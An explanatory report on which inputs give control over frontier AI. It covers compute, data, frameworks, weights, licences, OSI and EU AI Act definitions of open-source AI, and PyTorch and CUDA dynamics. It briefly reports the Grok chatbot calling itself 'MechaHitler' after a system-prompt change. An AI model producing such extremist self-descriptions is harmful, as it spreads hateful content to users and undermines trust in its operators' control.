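# Which Inputs Give Control over Frontier AI, and Which Openness Is Cosmetic

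## What goes into a frontier AI system, and what counts as controlling it?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. Building and deploying one takes six inputs: software frameworks, data, computing power, skilled people, a way to reach users, and the trained weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The label "open" often refers to the release of just one input, and recipients may still lack the other five. How much control they gain depends on which input a company publishes and what they already have.

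### From chips to users

Most developers disclose little about how they build their models. An exception is the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which released a family of six language models in November 2026 and described nearly every step of the work in a technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest model falls somewhat short of the frontier. The team compares it mainly with other downloadable models and finds it weakest in expert-level science. But it went through the same broad stages as a frontier model.

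Production starts with compute, the computing power of specialised AI chips. The K2 Team used servers connected by a fast network, each with eight H200 chips from the American company Nvidia. *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, describes how few firms are involved in making such a server. Nvidia and Google dominate chip design, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips, and ASML in the Netherlands supplies the machines that print the circuits. The largest owners of the data centres that house the chips are the hyperscalers: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Some AI developers own their chips and others rent. Compute also depends on electricity, and in some regions a new site waits five to seven years for a grid connection. Analysts compare fleets of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, with one Nvidia H100 as the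 unit.

A framework is software for building, training or serving models. Meta developed PyTorch, one of the best-known frameworks, and handed it to the Linux Foundation in 2022. Anyone may use it. The K2 Team wrote and published its own training framework, xLLM. Nvidia keeps one layer of software proprietary. That layer is CUDA, the programming interface that developers in practice need to use its chips.

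The next input is data. Language models learn from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens from web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. Some raw material is free, such as Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. News publishers and social media platforms hold much of the rest and sell access or refuse it. Developers also generate text themselves, as the K2 Team did to produce about 10 trillion tokens for pretraining.

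In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next token, and the training software adjusts its weights after each batch of predictions. The weights and the model's architecture together determine how it behaves. Pretraining uses most of the compute. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations, or FLOP, per token for each parameter (roughly, each weight) in use. The 375-billion-parameter model uses about 23.6 billion parameters per token, so its pretraining took roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP. One eight-chip server running at 40 per cent of its rated speed would need about 21 years to do that. Frontier developers use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and a leading system built from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers also run many small experiments first,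 as the K2 Team did to choose its mix of data. Compute used for experiments and training is called R&D compute, as opposed to compute that serves users.

Post-training covers the later stages of training, which shape a model's skills and conduct. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions, including ones for search and tool use, by reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts at a task and training favours the successful ones. The team merged the five into a single model in a few minutes, then finished with fine-tuning, which is further training to change what an existing model does. The whole stage took 13.3 days of running time. Elsewhere in the industry, post-training also takes a great deal of labour, much of it from low-paid contractors who rate model outputs in countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines. Distillation, which trains one model on the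 outputs of another, is a shortcut. It can spread capabilities even from models whose weights stay private, but it needs a stronger model to copy from, so it does not by itself advance the frontier.

Training produces a file of weights, which takes up 758 gigabytes for the largest K2-Horizon model. The eight chips in a single server have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, so one server can hold the model, though training it took a whole cluster. Anyone can download the file, which makes K2-Horizon an open-weight model. The team also published the pretraining data, the code and the training logs, so K2-Horizon has a strong claim to the stricter term open-source AI, which means a model released with what others need to use, study, modify and share it. People dispute how much training data that requires. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control.

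Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference, and every answer takes chip time. Users seldom interact with a model alone. The provider adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's message), filters, logs and an interface. ChatGPT, for example, is the system OpenAI built around the model GPT-5. Businesses that want a private model in their own products use an API, an interface to a model that stays on its provider's servers. Models reach users through deployment channels, which include apps, APIs, cloud marketplaces, download sites and use inside the developer's own company. Whoever runs an app or an API can set its price and turn customers away.

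### Why "open or closed" is the wrong question

The word "open" came to AI from software, where it worked well because one yes-or-no question, whether the source code is available, captures most of what matters. Source code is the human-readable text of a program, and whoever has it can inspect the program, change it and run it on almost any computer.

Nobel and colleagues argue that the habit is misleading in AI. Source code is only one part of an AI system, and often a minor one. They argue that the motives differ too, and read Meta's release of the Llama model weights as an attempt to make Llama the industry standard and undercut rivals who charge for access. The developer who decides to "open" a model also does not control the chips, the electricity or much of the data. They warn that governments that think of openness as all or nothing will more readily consider an outright ban.

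They propose replacing the choice between open and closed with eight components, each of which can be more or less open. Their August 2025 draft, *Unbundling AI Openness*, had seven; the published version adds the application layer, the software through which people use a model. The components map onto the six inputs as follows.

| Component | Input | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, including electricity | Compute | Chip firms, hyperscalers, utilities |
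| Data | Data | Publishers, platforms and developers; some public archives |
| Source code | Frameworks | Public projects for general tools, developers for their own training code |
| Model weights | Weights | The developer, or anyone with a copy |
| System prompts | Deployment channel | Whoever offers the product |
| Operational control and records (filters, documentation, usage logs) | Deployment channel | Whoever offers the product |
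| Application layer | Deployment channel | App makers, often the developer itself |
| Human layer | Skilled people | Employers, for as long as people stay |

The inputs don't fit perfectly into these layers. Usage logs are partly data because they can be used in the next round of training, and the human layer includes both researchers and the contractors who rate outputs.

The same article surveys ten leading models and shows how much the binary leaves out. Six of the ten had downloadable weights, but only one of those six, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, came with both its training code and some of its training data. None of the eight companies behind the ten models published ongoing records of how its models perform in use.

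There is still a case for focusing on weights, because nobody can recall them once copies have spread, and a regulator has reason to look hardest at a step it cannot undo. Nobel and colleagues acknowledge that weights cannot be recalled, but fault a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration for looking almost entirely at them. A bigger problem is that their definition of openness combines how transparent a component is, how accessible it is and how many people contribute to it, even though being able to read about a system is very different from being able to do something with it.

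### Four powers

In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found AI companies using the related term "democratisation" for four separate aims: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, a wider spread of its profits, and wider influence over how it is governed. The first three amount to more access. Governance covers decisions about whether, how and by whom AI should be used, developed and shared, and it can reduce access. If the public wants a dangerous system restricted, respecting that wish means fewer people can build on it. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) likewise describes conceptions of the term in AI research that centre on access.

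The rest of this report uses four powers adapted from that scheme. Running a model means producing answers with it on machines one owns or rents. API customers also get answers, but someone else runs the model and can stop. Adapting a model means changing what it does, mainly by fine-tuning. Seger and colleagues group this with building new models from scratch under "development", but the two need such different resources that this report treats building the next frontier model as a separate power. Deciding who gets access means setting the terms on which others may use or modify a model, and being able to enforce them. This is the part of governance most directly relevant to releases. The report leaves out profits because they result from holding the other powers.

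A hospital can hold some of these powers without the others. According to research that Nobel and colleagues cite, Meta's Llama 3.1 suggested diagnoses about as well as leading proprietary models did on difficult cases from a Boston teaching hospital. A hospital that downloads such a model can run it on its own server, so that patient records never leave the building, and can fine-tune it on those records. But it cannot build the model's successor. Even if it chose K2-Horizon, which includes the data and training code, pretraining on one server would take 21 years and produce a model from 2026. The hospital also controls access only to its own copy, so it can decide which of its doctors may use the model but not whether another hospital gets it.

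### A test for cosmetic openness

A release's openness is cosmetic for a given power if exactly the same people can exercise that power before and after the release. The same release may be more than cosmetic for another power.

Anthropic publishes the system prompts it uses for its Claude models but keeps the weights private. Publishing the prompts doesn't change which companies can run Claude, so it is cosmetic with respect to that kind of control. It does show readers which instructions shape the answers, and those instructions can matter a lot. In 2025, the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" within days of a change to its system prompt.

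"Could" has to mean practical ability, using money and machines that people have or can realistically get. A licence that allows everyone to train on 15 trillion tokens doesn't add anyone who lacks a cluster to the list. So a release lengthens a list only when somebody already had everything the power requires except the released input. The "before" list should reflect what people could have done without the release. If they could already download an equally good model, a new release lets many of them run that particular model but lets hardly anyone run a better one than they could before.

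The test is coarse and misses two effects that need separate attention. It measures who can do something but not how cheaply, so a release that halved costs for the same ten laboratories would count as cosmetic. It also leaves out influence that the publisher gains, such as a following among software developers, which Meta apparently sought with Llama.

### Inputs that copy and inputs that do not

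When someone downloads K2-Horizon, the K2 Team still has it. Code, weights and data can be copied without limit, and economists call such goods non-rival. Chips are rival, because while a chip works on one job, no one else can use it. The K2 Team shares its cluster with other workloads and needs rules about whose job goes first. Researchers' time and users' attention are also rival.

The line between copyable and scarce inputs is not clean. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that copying a dataset does not diminish it, but hosting it, documenting it and defending its licence all take scarce work. Owners can also keep a copyable file secret, though secrecy is fragile. In early 2023 Meta gave out the weights of its first LLaMA model case by case, and Seger and colleagues recount that the weights leaked to the public a week later. They also describe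 how Google researchers withheld the code for an image-generation technique for fear of misuse, but one outsider reproduced it in 11 days.

The difference affects how to read the two lists. Publishing a copyable input can add thousands of names at almost no cost to the publisher, and no one can remove them later. Chips, experts and audiences can only be lent, rented or shared. Time given to one party is unavailable to others, and the holder can usually end the arrangement. A laboratory that is on the "after" list because a cloud company rents it chips stays there only while the company agrees, so for these inputs the list should also record who could withdraw them.

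Most powers require both kinds of input, but in very different proportions. The hospital needs one server for as long as its doctors want answers, while a company training a frontier model needs tens of thousands of chips at once. The more chips, staff and users a power requires, the fewer people can gain it from a release of code, weights or data.

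## When is a model open, and when is "open" only a label?

Most developers who call a model open publish only some of its code, weights and data. The Open Source Initiative, a standards organisation, maintains the accepted definition of open-source software. That definition requires a program to come with its source code, in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. People disagree about what that form is for an AI model.

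### Why the software definition fits badly

The Open Source Initiative's FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, contrasts language models with the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. People wrote the kernel's source code, which anyone can read and a programmer can reliably use to rebuild the working program. A language model's weights are billions of numbers produced by training, and reading them doesn't tell anyone why the model gives a particular answer. Even the original developer may struggle to get the same result by training again. Someone who has only the weights can therefore run the model but cannot rebuild it.

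Still, weights are more useful than a program without its source code, which is very hard to change. Developers can fine-tune a model from its weights without the original training data. The preferred form therefore depends on the job. A hospital that wants to adapt a model mostly needs the weights, while a laboratory that wants to train its own version from scratch needs the data and the training code.

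*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) points out that software licences suit the code that defines a model's architecture but are an awkward match for its weights, which are data. Developers put software licences such as Apache 2.0 on weights anyway, and White and colleagues call the result an untested legal grey area.

### The 2024 definition and the dispute over data

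The Open Source Initiative released version 1.0 of its AI definition on 28 October 2024. The first release candidate, *The Open Source AI Definition*, requires a developer to supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough "that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* (2024) reported no material difference between that candidate and version 1.0.

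The Open Source Initiative's definition requires "data information", which doesn't always include the training data itself. Developers must share whatever training data they are legally free to pass on. For public web pages and data that others sell, they must list the sources and where to get them. For data they cannot share, such as patient records, a detailed description is enough. Volunteers tested the definition on existing models before its release. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. These results have no official standing because the Open Source Initiative doesn't certify models.

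Some critics think the definition is too weak. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports their argument that training data does the job of source code, because the weights encode statistical patterns drawn from it. On this view, a model with private training data is no more open source than a program with private code. The main counterargument is legal. All Things Open notes that EU copyright exceptions allow developers to train on copyrighted text but not to redistribute it. Requiring developers to release all their training data would therefore limit open-source AI to models trained on freely shareable material, while proprietary developers would face no such limit.

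Others object to a single pass mark for openness. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the software company Percona, criticized the "one size fits all" approach in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say* and wanted a spectrum of openness instead.

The legal argument is a good reason not to demand every dataset, but it leaves the "skilled person" test rather weak. The Open Source Initiative gives the example of a hospital that reads the description of another institution's patient data and assembles a similar dataset from its own records. A start-up with equally skilled staff but no patients couldn't do that. When data can't be shared, the definition guarantees that outsiders know what went into a model, but only some of them can use that knowledge to assemble a similar dataset.

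### Grading releases part by part

Several groups now grade releases by component. One such scheme, White and colleagues' Model Openness Framework, lists 17 components in three cumulative classes. Class III, the lowest, requires the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation. Class II adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model. Class I adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a research paper and weights saved at intermediate stages of training. The framework distinguishes completeness, or how many components a developer releases, from openness, or whether the licences are free of restrictions. A release loses its class if any required component has a restrictive licence.

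The European Open Source AI Index (2026), started by researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, has no such cut-off. It grew out of *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024), which scored models on 14 dimensions. The current version uses 12 and ranks models by their overall result. Its results can differ sharply from those of White and colleagues. BLOOMZ, a model from the research collaboration BigScience, ranked third in the index in August 2026, but White and colleagues refuse to call BLOOM, the model it is based on, open at all, because its licence restricts some uses.

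Two models released in 2025 show how much the meaning of "open" can vary. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, published Olmo 3.1 32B Think in December. The table is based on the index's entries *GPT OSS* and *OLMo*.

| Criterion | gpt-oss-120b | Olmo 3.1 32B Think |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Nothing found | Released, with its use documented |
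| Post-training data | Nothing found | Released |
| Base model weights | Same download as the final model | Downloadable |
| Final model weights | Downloadable | Downloadable |
| Training code | Nothing found | Released, including fine-tuning code |
| Code documentation | Nothing found | Thorough |
| Architecture | Described in the model card | Documented in detail |
| Preprint | Model card only | Detailed on data, training and evaluation |
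| Peer-reviewed paper | None | One conference paper |
| Model card | Detailed | Overview with links to the details |
| Datasheet | Nothing found | Released |
| Licence | Apache 2.0, weights only | Apache 2.0 |

Anyone with suitable hardware can run or fine-tune either model. With Olmo, a group that has a cluster can also repeat the training, change the mix of data and measure the effect. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, Ai2 also published intermediate checkpoints and training logs for the Olmo 3 family, so Olmo looks like a Class I release. The OpenAI model might not even reach Class III, which requires a summary of the training data. Its licence is as permissive as Olmo's, so a reader who checked only the licence would miss this difference.

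OpenAI's choice is the more common one among prominent models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's AI definition. This result covers only prominent releases. In the same publication, Mozilla's chief technology officer praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing its model's weights, data and training code. Free licences are much easier to find than data recipes. The Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data have an Initiative-approved licence.

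Critics use the term open-washing for marketing a model as open while withholding what people need to examine or rebuild it. In December 2025, the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 3 without the training data. Liesenfeld (2025), a founder of the European index, accused it of open-washing for treating "open-weight" and "open-source" as the same thing. Anyone with the weights can test how the model behaves, so he goes too far when he adds that proper evaluation is impossible without documented data. But without it, they can't easily check whether the test questions were in the training data, or whether Mistral had the right to use the texts it trained on.

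### How a licence can restrict a model anyone can download

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. The file is 1.56 terabytes, too large for the memory of the eight-chip server that can hold K2-Horizon. Anyone may download it, but the licence restricts how some of them may use it. A company that sells access to models as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

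A hospital can run the model for its own doctors without an agreement, but a large cloud company needs one to resell it, and such companies are best placed to offer the model to millions of people. Moonshot has thus kept some control over large-scale resale but not over private use. This restriction is new. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, compares the licence with the one for Kimi K2 a year earlier, which had only the display rule. He also credits Moonshot with calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source" in its own materials, so the charge of open-washing doesn't apply.

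It is less clear how well Moonshot could enforce these terms in court. The Open Source Initiative takes no position on whether copyright covers weights. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* reports that American firms are signing agreements with Moonshot anyway, and that these contracts would count as doing business with Moonshot if the US government put it on a sanctions list. So a clause that Moonshot wrote to earn money also gives the government a way to limit who offers the model.

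### Does openness spread power?

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024), in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*), argue that even complete openness would do little to spread power. They examine the models, data, labour, frameworks and computing power that make up AI. Openness can let outsiders inspect a system (transparency), use it for their own purposes (reusability) and build on it (extensibility). At its fullest, it permits some oversight and some experimentation with existing models. But a few companies dominate the development and deployment of AI at scale, and they conclude that openness alone does not change this. Citing the many open-source software projects that large technology companies co-opted, Widder, Whittaker and West argue that talk of "open" AI often makes the concentration of power worse.

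The conclusion also assumes that being able to inspect, use and extend a model doesn't give someone the means to compete with its maker. This is very plausible for building a frontier model, since downloading a model doesn't provide chips, staff or customers. The claim about motives is harder to establish in general, because a company can want to set an industry standard and still give users something valuable. Smith and colleagues argue more carefully that selective openness may help a firm shape technical standards without giving up meaningful control.

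The best reply is that building frontier models is only one kind of power. White and colleagues list five properties of open models that earlier research identified. More people can get the model, and they can customise it more deeply and adapt and run it on their own machines. The developer can neither withdraw access nor monitor use. A hospital with its own copy can therefore keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or stops serving hospitals. The Open Source Initiative thinks open weights fall well short of open source, but agrees that they free users from dependence on a single vendor.

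Willison found seven companies already offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, on the day he wrote about its release. A customer unhappy with one could switch to another, which is impossible when only the developer holds the weights. But most charged the same as Moonshot, and the larger hosts need Moonshot's agreement. Users without suitable hardware still have to rent it, often from one of the companies whose dominance worries Widder and colleagues.

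The reply rebuts the paper's title, since open-weight models are not "actually closed" to people who can run and adapt them. It does not rebut the paper's central claim, which is about concentration across the industry. Many hospitals could run their own models without increasing the number of companies able to build the next one.

### What the label is worth in EU law

The label also has legal value in the European Union, where the AI Act excuses open-source developers from some of the duties it places on anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a developer that qualifies does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators on matters such as training and testing, or supply documentation to companies that build products on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't need to appoint a representative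 there. It must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

For a model to qualify as open, its developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture, use, capabilities and limitations. The training data and training code can stay private. The licence must let people obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A model doesn't qualify if its licence bans commercial use or requires companies above a certain number of users to get an extra licence. Narrow safety restrictions are acceptable if they are proportionate and don't single out particular users. The developer cannot charge for the model but can sell optional support.

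The EU's conditions are strict about licence terms but, unlike the Open Source Initiative's, lenient about what a developer must reveal. gpt-oss-120b appears to meet the conditions on licensing and publication even though its training data and training code are unpublished, while Kimi K3 appears to fail because of its separate commercial agreements. The leniency about disclosure is hard to reconcile with one of the Act's stated reasons for the exemption, that public weights and basic information ensure a high level of transparency. Weights show very little about how a developer trained and tested a model, which is what the excused documentation would cover. The Commission can still request information from an exempt developer, but it must first recognise a need for it.

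The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. The law presumes this when training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The largest K2-Horizon model used about a fifth of that amount in pretraining. A developer whose open model crosses the threshold must provide the documentation, notify the Commission, and take steps to ensure the model's safety and security, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

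The 2026 amendments, which lawmakers called the Digital Omnibus, appear to have left this arrangement unchanged. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the main changes as later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions, wider permission to process personal data to detect bias, and a larger enforcement role for the EU's AI Office. IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53* (2026) reported that the political deal in May kept the transparency and copyright duties on their original timetable. Open releases do come up in connection with the new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. If users get around a system's safeguards, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), what counts as reasonable depends partly on how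 the provider released the system, for example as open source.

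## What does open training software give away?

Companies have opened frameworks more completely than any other input. PyTorch and its main rivals come with full source code under permissive licences, so the disputes over weights and training data hardly arise. But the companies that released them still have a lot of influence over AI development, and the software closest to Nvidia's chips remains private.

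### From a line of code to a chip

Suppose a researcher writes a line of Python that multiplies two large tables of numbers, the operation that takes up most of a language model's computing time. The framework sends the job to a chip and records the calculation so that it can later work out how to adjust the weights. The multiplication runs as a kernel, a small program for one operation on one kind of chip. On an Nvidia chip, the kernel often comes from cuBLAS, a library in Nvidia's CUDA software. A compiler can merge several operations into one kernel so the chip spends less time moving data to and from memory. After training, a serving engine such as vLLM groups requests from many users so the chip can process them together.

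| Layer | Examples | Open source? | Main maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving engine | vLLM, SGLang | Yes | Start-ups Inferact (vLLM) and RadixArk (SGLang), with outside contributors |
| Framework | PyTorch | Yes | PyTorch Foundation, with Meta doing most of the work |
| Framework | JAX, TensorFlow | Yes | Google |
| Compiler and kernel tools | XLA, Triton | Yes | Begun by Google (XLA) and OpenAI (Triton), now with many contributors |
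| Vendor libraries | CUDA | Mostly no | Nvidia |
| Vendor libraries | ROCm | Yes | AMD |

CUDA is free to download but supports only Nvidia's chips. Open code in a higher layer of software doesn't always remove that restriction. OpenAI published Triton as an open alternative for writing kernels, and anyone could read and change it. But *Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023) reported that Triton still worked only on Nvidia's chips, so its users had to buy from Nvidia. Triton has since gained support for AMD's chips.

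### What Meta and Google got back

Google released TensorFlow in 2015 and Meta released PyTorch in 2017. TensorFlow was much better than earlier open frameworks, and Widder and colleagues credit it with prompting Amazon, Microsoft and Meta to release their own. A student with one graphics card could now use the same tools as an engineer at Google, without writing the code for calculating weight adjustments or for running each operation on a chip.

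PyTorch spread quickly, and more than 18,000 organisations had used it by 2022, according to ITPro's *Meta passes PyTorch ownership to Linux Foundation*. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) cites data showing that almost 70 per cent of machine learning papers with published code use it. A start-up that uses PyTorch can therefore hire people who already know it, and build on other groups' code without first converting it from another framework.

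Meta benefits in the same way. Widder and colleagues argue that when academics write their models in PyTorch, Meta can easily put those models into its products, and that students who learn a company's framework also learn its way of working. Google had a more direct commercial motive because it designed TensorFlow to work well with TPUs, the AI chips it rents out through its cloud business.

These are plausible incentives, but Widder and colleagues don't measure how much either company gained. Some of the benefits also go to competitors, since OpenAI can hire a PyTorch expert as easily as Meta can. Releasing a framework doesn't guarantee control of the standard either. Researchers largely moved from Google's TensorFlow to PyTorch, which Meta controlled, and by 2020 Google was adapting its TPUs to run PyTorch.

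### Why a chip company gives software away

Economists call two products complements if people use them together, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. A company that sells one of them has a reason to make the other free. Nvidia sells chips, and good free software makes them more useful. The company gives away CUDA and pays engineers to improve PyTorch. Yue and Nagle counted 4,028 commits, or batches of code changes, from Nvidia staff between April 2020 and September 2023, more than from any other outside company on their list of leading contributors.

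CUDA also makes it expensive to leave Nvidia. Suppose a company plans to spend $10 million on Nvidia chips and could get the same performance from a rival for $8 million. If rewriting its code would take ten engineers a year, at $300,000 each, switching would cost $3 million to save $2 million, so the company stays. A company with a $10 billion budget would save $2 billion on chips, so switching would pay even if the rewrite cost a hundred times as much. These figures are invented, but they show why CUDA ties small customers to Nvidia more tightly than large ones.

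The largest buyers have diversified. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs. Anthropic runs Claude on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*. Smaller companies can't easily pay to rewrite their software for different chips, but they benefit if a chip maker adds PyTorch support for its hardware, because the chip maker then does much of that work once for everybody.

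### Does it matter who governs an open project?

PyTorch is an unusually good test because only its governance changed, while its licence continued to let anyone use, change and redistribute the code. In September 2022, Meta transferred the project to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. The new board included Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Microsoft alongside Meta.

Yue and Nagle tracked 4,138 contributors over 42 months around the transfer. Participation by outside companies rose by about 25 per cent, while Meta's fell, so the total number of active contributors increased only slightly. The increase among outside companies came from chip makers. Cloud providers and companies that build applications with PyTorch contributed at about the same rate as before.

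Their explanation is that chip makers had more to fear from Meta than application developers did. AMD could spend months making PyTorch work with its chips, and Meta could then drop support for them. AMD could legally copy PyTorch and maintain its own version, but it would have struggled to persuade users to switch. Application developers depend only on PyTorch's general commands, which Meta had little reason to change. After the transfer, Meta could no longer decide alone to drop support for a chip.

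The timing makes the result less certain. OpenAI launched ChatGPT two months after the transfer, which gave chip makers another reason to invest in AI software. Yue and Nagle compare PyTorch with TensorFlow to account for such trends, but the boom could still have made PyTorch in particular more attractive to chip makers. Nagle's laboratory also receives funding from the Linux Foundation, although the foundation had no role in the study.

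Meta kept much of its practical control over PyTorch. Its employees have made about 71 per cent of all commits, and as of July 2024 only they could give final approval to changes. The board deals mainly with business matters and left the technical leadership in place. In April 2026 the director of PyTorch engineering was still a Meta employee (van Greunen, Basile and Ko, *TorchTPU*, 2026). The transfer made it harder for Meta to shut out a chip maker, but Meta's engineers still do most of the work and so have the most influence over what gets built.

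Companies have since made similar transfers of agent protocols, which are shared rules for connecting AI agents (models that carry out tasks using other software) to tools and to each other. Google gave its Agent2Agent protocol to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. That December, Anthropic gave its Model Context Protocol to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation. OpenAI and Google had adopted Anthropic's protocol months earlier, so the transfer can't explain why they did. It does reassure them that Anthropic can't change the rules alone to favour Claude, though Anthropic still decides who may use Claude.

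### How far the tie to CUDA has loosened

Google's first attempt to run PyTorch on TPUs, in 2020, required developers to modify their code and couldn't keep up with new PyTorch features. In October 2026 Google released an open-source replacement, TorchTPU, which it built with Meta. A developer can often move a model to TPUs by changing "cuda" to "tpu" in the code. Simpson (2026), in *Introducing TorchTPU*, reports that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, run this way.

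Getting a model to run on TPUs is easier than getting it to run fast. *TorchTPU*, by Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026), explains that many models process information in blocks of 64 numbers, which suits Nvidia's chips, but that TPUs are most efficient with blocks of 128 or 256. Developers who want full speed may have to redesign part of the model. Scale is another limit. Google has tested training with TorchTPU on up to 8,000 TPUs, according to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026), while Basile and colleagues describe the largest models as running on clusters of around 100,000 chips.

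Amazon released a similar tool for its Trainium chips, TorchNeuron, in the same week, though it is still in public beta. *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Amazon also contributed code to PyTorch that separates several features from Nvidia's hardware. This could help every rival chip maker, including those that can't afford to build a tool like TorchTPU.

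*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Meta and AMD, provides the best evidence on performance. AMD provides tools that translate CUDA code automatically, but the translated code is often slow. One reason is that Nvidia's chips process threads (parallel streams of calculation) in groups of 32, while AMD's use groups of 64. The engineers redesigned models and tuned kernels, which made training up to 1.5 times as fast as with a direct translation. AMD's MI350X chips then averaged 101 per cent of the speed of Nvidia's B200s, and Meta now trains on tens of thousands of the AMD chips.

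That result comes from a narrow test. The models recommend content to Meta's users and are quite different from language models. Meta also ran the Nvidia chips at 750 watts, below their usual 1,000, while the AMD chips ran at 1,000. Zhang and colleagues say they have optimised language model training on more than 2,000 AMD chips, but they give no performance figures for it.

AI is making the rewriting itself much cheaper. Meta's agents compile translated code, read the error messages and correct the code until it works. Anthropic says its model Claude Mythos Preview cut the work of preparing AMD's MI355X chips from as long as 12 months to about three days (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*). The three-day figure covers only one model and only prompt processing, the step in which a model reads its input. Still, if porting costs fall anywhere near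 that much, the company with the $10 million budget in the example above should switch too.

Huawei is trying to build an alternative outside the American companies' systems. In August 2025 it announced that it would open-source CANN, its equivalent of CUDA for its Ascend chips. This is again the complement strategy, because Huawei sells the chips. Open code lets customers fix faults and add kernels without waiting for Huawei, but they still need Ascend chips to run it. A customer that moves from CUDA to CANN would have to rewrite its code again to leave Huawei.

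### Who can do more because the software is open?

Open software lets many more organisations run and adapt models. A hospital with downloaded weights and a suitable server still needs a serving engine, and few hospitals could write one. The release of any one engine matters less, because a hospital that couldn't use vLLM could use SGLang. PyTorch provides tools for fine-tuning, which would otherwise be beyond most organisations that have weights and a few chips.

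It is hard to find a developer that had everything else it needed to build a frontier model and got the software from an open framework. Anyone who can pay for tens of thousands of chips can probably pay engineers to write a framework. Google wrote two, and even the much smaller K2-Horizon project wrote its own training software. Releasing any single framework therefore looks cosmetic as a way to share the ability to build a frontier model.

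The case for open frameworks is stronger when they are considered as a group. They sped up the research that every laboratory draws on, and they let small teams show results before anyone would fund a large cluster. If every framework had stayed private, there might be fewer frontier developers today. That can't be tested, but good shared software seems to have been an important condition for the field's growth, though it never made up for a lack of chips.

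Open training software that supports more kinds of chips could still let another company become a frontier developer. A company that can get TPUs but whose code depends on CUDA might lack only the software. But so far, the companies that have most clearly benefited, such as Meta and Anthropic, could already train large models.

Open frameworks don't change who controls access to frontier models. PyTorch's users can't be cut off from it, but its licence requires little more of them than crediting the original developers. So OpenAI, which uses PyTorch, can build a model with it and keep the weights private.

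## What can you do with released weights?

Publishing a model's weights gives away more than publishing a framework, because the weights are the finished model. Anyone with suitable chips can use them without dealing with the developer again. An API customer may get equally good answers, but the provider runs the model and sets the terms.

### Downloading a model compared with renting access

| Ability | Someone who downloads the weights | API customer |
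|---|---|---|
| Running the model privately | Prompts and answers can stay on their own machines | The provider receives every prompt |
| Keeping a version | As long as they keep the file and hardware that can run it | Until the provider changes or retires it |
| Inspecting the internals | Can see the weights and every step of the calculation | Sees the output and whatever else the provider shows |
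| Fine-tuning | Any kind they have the skill and chips for | Only if the provider offers it, and the result stays with the provider |
| Compressing | Can trade some quality for a smaller file | Cannot |
| Changing what the model refuses | Their decision | Only within the provider's rules |
| Redistributing | Can pass on the original or a modified version, subject to the licence | Cannot |

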